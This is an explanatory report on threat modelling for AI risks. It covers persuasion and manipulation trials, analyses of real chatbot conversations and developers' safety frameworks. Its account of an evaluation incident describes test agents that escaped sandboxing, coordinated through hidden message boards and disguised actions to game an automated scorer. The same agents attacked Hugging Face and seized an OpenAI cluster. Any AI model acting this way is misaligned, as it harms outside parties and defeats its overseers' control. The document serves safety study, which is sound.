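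The volume of text a model produces is the closest thing to a bottleneck here, but limiting it would only help a little. Capping the length and speed of replies would remove about four points of persuasive effect. The model would still argue as well as a trained debater, and could do so with millions of people at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

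### From a trial to an election

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again. Among those from the policy experiments who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

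Suppose 30 million people vote in an election and a campaign gets 2% of them, or 600,000, to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, the median length in the policy experiments. Suppose also, generously, that every point of agreement adds a percentage point to the chance of voting for the campaign's candidate. Conversations on the eve of the election would win about 77,000 votes, or 0.26% of the total, while those held ten months earlier would win about 11,000, or 0.04%. Either gain could decide a very close race, but most races aren't that close, and a rival with its own chatbot could win many of the votes back.

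The 2% is probably the hardest part to achieve. Participants in the trial had signed up for paid surveys, but a campaign would have to find people willing to argue about policy with a stranger without pay. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. They also didn't measure votes. However, people may talk to AI models many times, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

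### Tests of manipulative behaviour

A developer can also test for behaviour that would contribute to the harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as getting them to move their money into a riskier fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the rest.

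In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with the instruction and 8.8% without it, but the instruction made no significant difference to how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Training a model to stop using these tactics would be worthwhile for its own sake, but it might leave the model just as persuasive. That would fit the evidence that AI persuades mostly by making many claims.

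The effects were largest for investments and smallest for health, where the model without the manipulative instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs. However, the health cards were unusually persuasive, and this higher baseline makes the topics harder to compare. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A single "manipulation score" would hide these differences.

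King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in these controlled settings doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues add that experiments on single conversations only partly address manipulation of groups or whole societies, and they didn't test how useful the model would be for writing propaganda that people read elsewhere.

### What real conversations show

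To find out what happens outside a trial, researchers can study conversations that people have anyway. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user:

- the user comes away with false beliefs about reality
- the user hands moral judgements over to the AI
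- the user lets the AI take personal decisions or actions that don't reflect the user's own values

The study used Claude models to rate each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and excluded users with malicious intent. The remaining conversations were close to a pure case of harm without a threat actor.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this problem. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

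These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates may be higher, since few users return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

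But the 0.076% could also be too high. Over 95% of the automated ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. A developer that relied on user ratings would therefore get no warning, and training on those ratings might make the problem worse. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the data don't show whether the models or the users changed.

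### Following people and societies over time

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't see dependence build up. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see that. A developer could randomly give half of a group of consenting users an assistant that asks for their view before it offers advice, then compare the two halves' decisions after a year. A company with a billion users could recruit 58,000 people per group, which few universities could do.

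Even a year-long trial would miss effects on people who don't use AI. Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which AI systems displace people from the economy and culture until people can no longer control either. They suggest that teams of people and AI might come before this displacement. If such teams outcompete people working alone but produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, the economy could drift away from what people want even though no team intends it.

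Society-wide indicators could reveal such a drift. Researchers might measure shared knowledge by asking supporters of rival parties the same factual questions every year, and human influence by tracking how many decisions about loans or benefits a person can still overturn. It is harder to tell whether AI caused a change. Suppose the share of people who accept a set of basic facts falls from 70% to 64% among heavy AI users and from 70% to 68% among everyone else. The extra four-point drop suggests that AI contributed, but heavy users may also be younger or get their news from different places, which could explain the difference.

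### How developers classify manipulation

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside biological and cyber risks, and its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

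OpenAI argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria, one of which is that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The blogger thezvi called the argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI is right that a developer can't repair public debate alone, but a criterion that prioritises sudden harms will tend to exclude slow ones, however large they become.

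OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a different document, its governance framework, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It is the only one of the four without capability tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory".

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The Google DeepMind framework of April 2026 keeps the level and still treats it as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm at severe scale. The company argues against very costly security for such a model's weights, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable if somebody is measuring the harm, but otherwise its slowness mostly makes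 it easier to miss.

Both companies define manipulation mainly as something people do on purpose with a model. Neither definition clearly covers a user who gradually stops trusting their own judgement with no manipulator involved.

### Whether model tests are still worth running

OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is often a better response to manipulation than testing before release. There is a good case for this, because the harm depends on how many people talk to the model, what they talk about and which country they are in, and a developer can't learn any of that from the model alone. Social scientists also have more experience than AI evaluators in measuring changes in trust or belief.

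But monitoring starts only once people are already exposed, and a developer can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. The developer also can't see how an influence campaign uses text that the campaign generated with the model and posted elsewhere.

Tests before release are still useful for the narrower purpose of comparing a new model with the previous one. In the persuasion experiments, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A developer could measure a new model's accuracy before release and could also check whether the model is more likely to confirm a delusion.

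The developer can then use the test result to set an exposure limit for monitoring. Suppose it would accept at most 20,000 extra harmful decisions, and its trial can't rule out an effect of half a percentage point. Exposure then can't exceed four million people (20,000 ÷ 0.005). If monitoring finds 12 million, as in the earlier example, the developer should change how the model handles those conversations or run a trial large enough to show that the effect is smaller.

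## Finding pathways that the threat model missed

Every test described so far covers a pathway to harm that someone wrote down, so an assessment can look complete and still miss some pathways. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart listed complete threat modelling among the assumptions that developers should have to justify. They thought a developer might achieve it for misuse, where the developer only has to find the pathways that attackers would find. Threat modelling is much harder to complete when AI systems act on their own, because a system may find a pathway that no person has considered.

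### Why pathways go missing

| Cause of the gap | Example | Question that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody imagined the actor | A well-meaning engineer gives an AI agent too much access | Who could cause this harm without wanting to? |
| The designer left out a branch | The ransom group threatens to publish files instead of locking them | What would the actor do if this step failed? |
| The designer judged a step impossible | Amateurs attack a power plant | What would have to change for this to work? |
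| A new tool appeared | An automated laboratory replaces skilled hands | What can people buy now that they couldn't buy last year? |
| The risk was hard to measure | An agent works for days without supervision | Which risks have no test because nobody knows how to build one? |
| The assessment itself was dangerous | Models under test attack an outside company | What could go wrong while the test is running? |

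Brainstorming helps mostly with the first two causes. In the other cases, someone may have known about the pathway and set it aside for a reason that seemed good at the time. The remedy there is to record that reason and revisit it, as the IAEA does with excluded adversaries.

### Requiring that a risk be measurable

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 shows how a developer can set a risk aside on purpose. OpenAI gives a capability thresholds and required safeguards only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

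- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the AI system to severe harm
- measurable, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for that harm
- severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new, meaning that nobody could achieve the same outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021
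- instantaneous or irremediable

OpenAI puts capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five of its criteria into "research categories". These include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these categories, but it sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

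A threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger anything, so there is good reason to want measurability. But whether a risk is measurable depends on how advanced the science of testing is, which has little to do with how dangerous the risk is. New risks will tend to fail this criterion because nobody has had time to build the tests.

thezvi objected that the framework covers only specific, named things that might go wrong. The previous version had treated "unknown unknowns" as a category of threat in its own right, while the new approach is to revise the framework once they become known. He also complained that it divides danger between malicious users and misaligned models, and leaves out mistakes and the interaction of many agents.

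The objection to the criterion seems right, although the research categories have some effect. If OpenAI rates a model High in any tracked category, for example, it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. For sandbagging, OpenAI may assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. Developers could apply this kind of cautious assumption more widely. If they can't measure long-range autonomy, they can assume that a model has it, and limit how long agents run and what they can connect to.

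A developer can't write a test for unknown threats, but it might reserve, say, a tenth of its evaluators' time for open-ended searching, and stop any run in which an agent does something that nobody can explain. This would be a practical use for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category of unknown threats.

### Outside reviewers look for a way around an argument

Google DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, described earlier, relied on tests of stealth and situational awareness. The six reviewers behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, drew up their own list of pathways to severe harm. They wanted to know whether any of them required neither ability, and they found several:

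- Staff hand over more and more work to AI until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. This can happen even if the model is perfectly well-meaning.
- An engineer gives a coding agent too much access. The agent changes the settings of a cloud service, the change passes the usual checks, and the service later fails under normal load, taking payment processors, airlines and hospitals down with it.
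- A safety researcher runs an evaluation in a test environment with too much access, and the agent establishes itself outside the company.

In the second example, the model only has to be unreliable and able to write code. The third requires skill at hacking and long-term planning, and the reviewers thought stealth and situational awareness would help but weren't necessary. They considered both scenarios moderately plausible unless the company added further defences, but they made this judgement with little information about how Google DeepMind uses its models.

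The main claim of the argument in Google DeepMind's paper, as written in the company's diagram, was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, with no mention of scheming. Google DeepMind could fairly reply that most of the text is about scheming, which excludes an outage caused by bad settings, but a manager who read only the main claim would think it covered much more than the tests did. Researchers at the company had also discussed mistakes and multi-agent risks in an earlier paper, but the company's safety framework covered neither, so some of its own staff could have filled these gaps in the threat model.

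The reviewers' method is worth copying. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed anything. Together, these lists already contained many of the points that the later, structured review developed. The whole review took about four person-months, but a developer with less time could still ask several people to read a threat model separately and compare notes.

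### The Hugging Face incident

The reviewers' third scenario was close to what happened at OpenAI that summer. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw. It had switched off the usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect what the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents shared a service for installing software, and they found ways to leave each other messages and get online through it.

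Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer apparently did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. A designer who had asked what a model could gain by attacking Hugging Face would probably have dismissed the possibility of such an attack.

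OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents getting online when they shouldn't have.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They repaired it, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

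By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back online. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until July 20. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the wider implications of the early signs were "not yet understood". Responders repaired a security fault, but they had no threat model in which cooperation between separate test runs was itself a danger. Knowing that the activity came from a hacking test may even have made it look normal to them.

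Several people had described parts of the incident beforehand.

| Part of the incident | Who had described it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A test that causes the harm it tests for | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Their example was a model that spreads copies of itself |
| A model that gets past its sandbox or monitoring | OpenAI's framework, 2025 | The stated danger was that OpenAI would lose track of other risks, with no mention of an attack on outsiders |
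| An evaluation with too much access | The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case, April 2026 | They blamed human error, but the agents also found unknown flaws |
| Many copies of a model that pool their access | The same reviewers | They left it as a topic for further study |

In the last row, the reviewers warned that agents with limited permissions could together have almost the access of a network administrator if they could communicate. The reviewers didn't know whether agents could communicate. About two weeks after the date on their paper, an agent in training at OpenAI left its first message for other agents.

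The usual threat models fit the incident poorly. It wasn't misuse, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It only partly resembled scheming. The agents tried to disguise what they had done, but mostly to fool the automated scorer, and they were open about it in their written reasoning. The damage was also far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework. Separate documents already covered nearly all the parts of this pathway, but apparently nobody had put them together and tested the result.

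The incident also shows a drawback of the earlier advice to remove refusals, allow large budgets and set very hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the more they reasoned. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Removing broken tasks would be a simple precaution, though evaluators can't always tell a broken task from a very hard one.

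Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has described incidents involving the AI Security Institute and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face incident. Before running an assessment, a developer should therefore write a threat model for the assessment itself, with the model under test as the actor and everything connected to the test environment as a possible target.

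### Searching without a threat model

Evaluators who work from a threat model start with a harm and test whether an AI system could cause it, while in open-ended discovery they observe the system or the people who use it without choosing a harm first.

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts explore the model or criticise the threat model | New combinations of known dangers; hidden assumptions | Anything outside the experts' experience | Skilled people's time |
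| Automated capability discovery, in which one AI model invents tasks for another | Unexpected abilities, across thousands of tasks | Tasks that the inventing model can't think of or can't mark | Computing power, and people to check the surprises |
| Automated auditing, in which an AI model probes another or reads its records | Rare misconduct | Misconduct the auditor doesn't recognise; altered records | Computing power, and false alarms |
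| Study of real use | What users and agents actually do | Use that the developer can't see | Privacy, and harm that has already happened |

Automated methods are attractive because rare behaviour takes many runs to find. An auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000. But more runs don't help if the conditions are wrong. An auditor that ran agents one at a time could do a million runs and never see a message board, because each agent would have no other agent to message.

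An automated audit also finds mostly the kinds of behaviour it was designed to detect. After the incident, OpenAI used AI to search the records of millions of past runs, and found that several kinds of misconduct had become more common during the training that led to the model chiefly responsible. The review found this partly because OpenAI now knew what had happened and had improved its monitoring to catch such behaviour.

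Large searches produce false alarms too. Suppose that 100 records out of a million are important, and that an auditor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People would then have to read about 10,000 records, fewer than one in 100 of which would matter. At ten minutes each, this would take one person nearly ten months of full-time work.

The independent investigation gives an idea of the resources needed to study behaviour in detail. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, each so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agent had disguised at least one of its actions. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or check OpenAI's own account. If three specialists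 with that much help still had an incomplete picture of one week, routine monitoring will probably miss a good deal.

Studying real use, as Anthropic did with its banned accounts, is the slowest method because the developer learns about a pathway only after someone has tried it, which may be too late if the harm is catastrophic.

None of these methods can support an inability argument. A developer can rule something out when a model fails a well-chosen test, but learns much less when an open-ended search finds nothing, because nobody knows how much there was to find. Developers need both approaches. Testing based on the threat model should get most of the effort when the pathways are well understood, as with ransom attacks. Open-ended searching should get a larger share when a system can do something new, such as working in large groups.

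### Estimating how many pathways are missing

Designers can apply capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to lists of pathways to get a rough idea of how many a search has missed. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose two teams separately list the ways in which a model could cause a certain harm. Team A lists 20 and Team B lists 15, and 10 pathways are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10, or 25. Team B found half of Team A's pathways, so if B is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 are half of the total. The estimate is therefore

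N = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

and about five pathways are still missing. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily put the total anywhere between 25 and about 36.

The calculation assumes that every pathway is equally easy to find and that one team's list doesn't depend on the other's. Experts with the same training tend to think of the same things, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 60 pathways, 18 obvious and 42 obscure. Team A lists 15 obvious and 5 obscure pathways, and Team B lists 12 and 3. If the teams choose independently within each group, they will share about 10 of the obvious pathways (15 × 12 ÷ 18) and probably none of the obscure ones. The lists again contain 20 and 15 pathways, with 10 in common, so the estimate is again 30. But the teams have found only 25 pathways between them, so they have missed 35, rather than the five that the estimate implies.

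Discussion makes this worse. If the teams talked first and ended up with 14 pathways in common, they would have found only 21 between them, and the formula would put the total at about 21.4. They would have found fewer pathways but would seem to have found nearly all of them. This is another reason to have people write their lists alone, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team knows only about computer security and the other only about laboratories, their lists may have only two pathways in common, which gives an estimate of 150. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one pathway, since a stolen password and an unpatched flaw could be counted as two pathways or as two branches of one.

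Experts so often think alike that it is usually safest to treat the result as a minimum. If the teams have found 25 pathways and the estimate is 30, they have good reason to keep looking. An estimate of 25 would be weak evidence that the list is complete, and a pathway that neither team can imagine doesn't affect either number. The designer can learn more by adding a third team with a different background. If it finds many new pathways, the first two teams were probably thinking alike.

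### Turning a discovery into a threat model

A discovery is of little use to an assessor until it becomes something to test. The work could go like this:

1. Confirm what happened, if possible by reproducing it in a safer setting.
2. Separate the conditions that mattered from those that were accidental.
3. Fill in the parts of a threat model, from the actor to the stated assumptions.
4. Change one part at a time to look for related pathways.
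5. Derive a test, and decide in advance what each result would mean.

In the Hugging Face incident, the conditions that mattered probably included the shared service, the unsolved tasks and the very long runs. OpenAI also names four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt each other's goals. The choice of target was more accidental, since the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold something useful and could have inferred the same about another company.

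The actor in the new threat model is therefore a group of agents that were supposed to be separate, and its resources include everything that any one of them can reach. OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated cyber attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by human attention. This also affects older threat models, such as the ransom example, where the number of attempts was limited to what four people could manage. If a group of agents could run the attacks, the designer would have to re-estimate that number.

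For the fourth step, the designer might change the target from an outside company to the developer itself. The agents later followed this pathway, gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters between July 13 and 19. Other variations are agents that work for a customer, or agents from different developers that meet on the public internet.

OpenAI has already taken the fifth step by building an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Even that reduction may not be enough. If 4% of 30,000 running agents would misbehave, a hundredfold drop would reduce their number from 1,200 to 12, and a single agent was enough to start the main message board.

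The new test also uses the same tasks as the evaluation where the incident happened. A model could learn to behave well on those tasks and still cooperate with other agents when it gets stuck on something else. The designer should therefore keep some variations of the test out of training, each with different tasks and a different shared service, and use them to check whether the behaviour has changed more generally.

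## Documenting, reviewing and revising the threat model

A threat model may stay in use long after its designers have moved on. Someone else then has to decide whether a new AI model changes its conclusions. That person needs to know why the designers chose its pathways, what they assumed and what they left out. An outside reviewer needs the same information.

### What a reviewer needs

For the ransom example, the record might look like this (the entries are invented).

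| Entry | Ransom example |
|---|---|
| Scenarios considered | 14, of which the designer chose three to test |
| Scenarios rejected, with reasons | Attacks with an insider's help, because such groups rarely know one |
| Assumptions | IT staff stop 80% of intruders who try to spread |
| Sources | Two collections of incident reports, four specialists |
| Link from each test to a step | The simulated network tests spreading; no test covers moving the money |
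| Result that would change the conclusion | Volunteers with the model succeed in over 60% of attempts |
| Dissent | One specialist thinks most groups fail at collecting payment |
| Expiry | In six months, or at the next new model if that comes sooner |

The dissent entry is useful if events don't go as expected. For example, if more groups break into networks but ransom payments don't rise, the designer should go back to the specialist who disagreed.

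Designers can easily leave rejected scenarios out of the documentation, since nobody tests them. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (first published in December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining which risks they exclude. Another developer, Cohere, says it leaves out autonomous AI systems because studies of them often lack "clear theoretical threat models". This reason is weak because it treats the absence of a threat model as an argument against writing one, but a reviewer can at least check whether it is still true.

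Two standards from 2025 each cover part of the record. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents that accompany a new model. Under STREAM, developers report what each test measures, how that relates to a threat, how the evaluators ran the test and how the result affected their conclusion. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, but the code leaves the number and detail of the scenarios largely to them. A developer could follow STREAM carefully and still test the wrong step, or write good scenarios for the EU without showing which test belongs to which step. The designer's own record therefore has to link the tests to the scenarios.

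### SaferAI's rating of published threat models

SaferAI's score for threat modelling has three parts:

- 40% for publishing a risk model for every type of risk, with dangerous details removed, along with the scenarios considered and the experts involved
- 40% for the method, such as using fault trees to break pathways into measurable steps, adding what testers discover, and giving priority to severe and probable risks
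- 20% for review by independent experts who are accountable for their opinions

The table gives the scores of five large developers, from the version that SaferAI revised in 2026.

| Developer | Publication | Method | Outside review | Total for threat modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| xAI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 9% | 25% | 18% |
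| Google DeepMind | 25% | 9% | 0% | 13% |

The other seven scored between 4% and 15%. Meta leads because it explains how it works back from catastrophic outcomes to threat scenarios, but SaferAI criticises it for not breaking its causal pathways down into individual steps. xAI, by contrast, lists five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, but barely describes how it arrived at them. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would get only 49%.

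Some of the scores are generous. Anthropic's 50% for outside review is based on expected audits of how well it protects its models from theft, and SaferAI found no outside review of the company's main risk models. Without that credit, Anthropic's total would be under 19%.

The rating covers only what developers commit to in their frameworks, so a company with excellent private threat models could score badly. It also measures whether a process exists rather than how good it is. The scores are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can check than of how well developers understand the threats. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. It rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since replaced.

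### Why developers withhold details

The best reason to withhold part of a threat model is that it could help an attacker. An attacker who read a detailed account of which step stops most people from making a weapon would know where to concentrate. Microsoft promises to publish information about its models "with care taken to minimize information hazards". Published test questions can also leak into training data and inflate later scores.

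Developers also have a legal reason to be vague. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate" than a promise to test every model against three named scenarios. The law may discourage the precise commitments that would make a framework useful.

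A threat model can be kept secret from the public and still be shown to reviewers. The NRC keeps the number of attackers in its design basis threat secret, but GAO still investigated how the agency chose its threat and published its criticisms. xAI's framework has a weak version of this arrangement, under which the company "may" give unredacted documents to vetted testers or government agencies.

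Some omissions are also hard to defend on security grounds. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing how many scenarios a developer considered or how it defines "low-skilled", a definition Zhang found missing from some policies.

### Testing the threat model

A reviewer with little time should start with the assumptions that could change the decision. In the ransom example, suppose the developer would accept up to 16 successful attacks a year with the model, and expects eight because it assumes IT staff will stop 80% of the 40 that would otherwise succeed. There will be 12 if the staff stop only 70%, or if there are 150 groups instead of 100. Either mistake alone leaves the total under the limit, but both together bring it to 18. Reviewers should therefore test assumptions in pairs, especially when one cause could make both false. A new open-weight model, for example, might attract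 more groups and help them avoid the IT staff.

This only tests assumptions that somebody wrote down. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main limitation of current risk analysis is that analysts can't list the possible catastrophes. It also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones. It proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, and combining this with quantitative analysis. Such scenarios would help SaferAI, for example, because it prefers historically common cyber attacks and its nine scenarios don't include an amateur attack on a power plant.

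Developers can also test the reviewers by planting errors. In the small test described earlier, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve estimates, and their one expert reviewer objected to all three. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. The number of correct estimates a reviewer questions matters just as much, because someone who objects to nine of the twelve at random will include all three false ones 38% of the time, while someone who objects to only three at random has a 1 in 220 chance of doing so.

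Developers could also use a larger test to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. Suppose a developer plants 10 errors, and reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are equally easy to find, there were about 15 in total and 3 remain. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to plant errors that are easier to notice than the ones they make by accident. Developers should also delete a branch of the pathway and see whether anyone notices, because a reviewer who can spot a wrong percentage may still overlook a missing branch, such as the ransom group threatening to publish the files.

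### Forecasts that can fail

A threat model is easier to test if it predicts something. Suppose the ransom model predicts ten successful attacks a year. If attacks are independent, there is a 14% chance of seeing 14 or more even if the prediction is right, but only about a 1.4% chance of seeing 18 or more. The developer could decide in advance to reopen the threat model at 18. (Real attacks come in waves and victims don't report all of them, so a real trigger would need a wider margin.)

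*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to much rarer harms. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what led to it. The paper, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

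In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper says he expects the cause of a major attack to be an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. He counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This forecast could be hard to prove wrong, because after an attack with a closed model, nearly everyone will conclude that its safeguards were poor. It would be easier to test if "poorly safeguarded" were defined beforehand, for example as having safeguards that experts can get past in under an hour.

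Casper also thought that an open-weight model might match the cyber capabilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open models stay about six months behind. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks could be used to score this forecast. For example, it could count as correct if, by that date, an open-weight model has completed one of them, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts, as the later version of Mythos Preview did. Kimi K3 had managed one in ten by August.

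The predictions about a major attack may take much longer to test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes several terrorist uses of AI, none on the scale of a mass-casualty attack. The article draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who described using leading AI systems to operate captured weapons, study failed attacks and improve their security.

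These uses are a problem for threat models that end in a single catastrophe, because each gives a small benefit and most involve conventional weapons, which fall outside the cyber, biological and chemical categories. They also make it harder to decide what counts as "AI-enabled". If a group that consults AI about everything kills 60 people, someone has to judge whether the attack would have succeeded without AI. Forecasters should decide how to answer this baseline question before an attack happens.

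### When to reopen the threat model, and who decides

Different events affect different parts of a threat model, so the developer doesn't have to redo everything each time.

| Trigger | Example | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It gets past the step that stopped the previous one | Bottlenecks and tests |
| New tool | A service sells ready-made attack software | The actor's resources and the baseline |
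| Incident | Agents under test attack an outside company | The list of actors and pathways |
| Changed defence | IT staff now stop only 65% of intruders | Chances of success |
| Failed forecast | Attacks rise much faster than predicted | The estimates behind the forecast, and any recorded dissent |

New models are the easiest review trigger to write down. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to testing every three months or when performance increases sixfold. Developers pay less attention to changes in risk outside their own models, such as changes in what attackers can do. Ten of the twelve developers in SaferAI's rating scored 10% or less for monitoring these changes. G42 is unusual in naming near misses, including those at other companies, as a reason to consider monitoring new capabilities.

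Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the board approved the policy, and the company had to consult an outside trust about changes. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that might be involved, but the third framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who would object to a bad revision.

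When a developer reviews a threat model, analysts should judge whether the threat has changed before the company's leaders or a regulator decide how much risk to accept. The same order applies when the developer first writes the model, with analysts assessing the threat before anyone decides how much risk to accept.

### Keeping old results comparable

Revising a test can make a more capable model look less capable. Suppose models A and B reached the marked machine in 40% and 60% of runs on the old simulated network, and the developer had set its limit at 60%. Evaluators then build a more realistic network, where a new model, C, succeeds in 45% of runs. C looks weaker than B and seems safely under the limit.

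To check this, the evaluators run A and B on the new network, where they score 20% and 35%. C is therefore better than B, and B's 60% on the old network corresponds to about 35% on the new one. Keeping the limit at 60% on the new network would therefore relax it. Two models give only a rough conversion, so evaluators should keep several old models available and run both tests on each.

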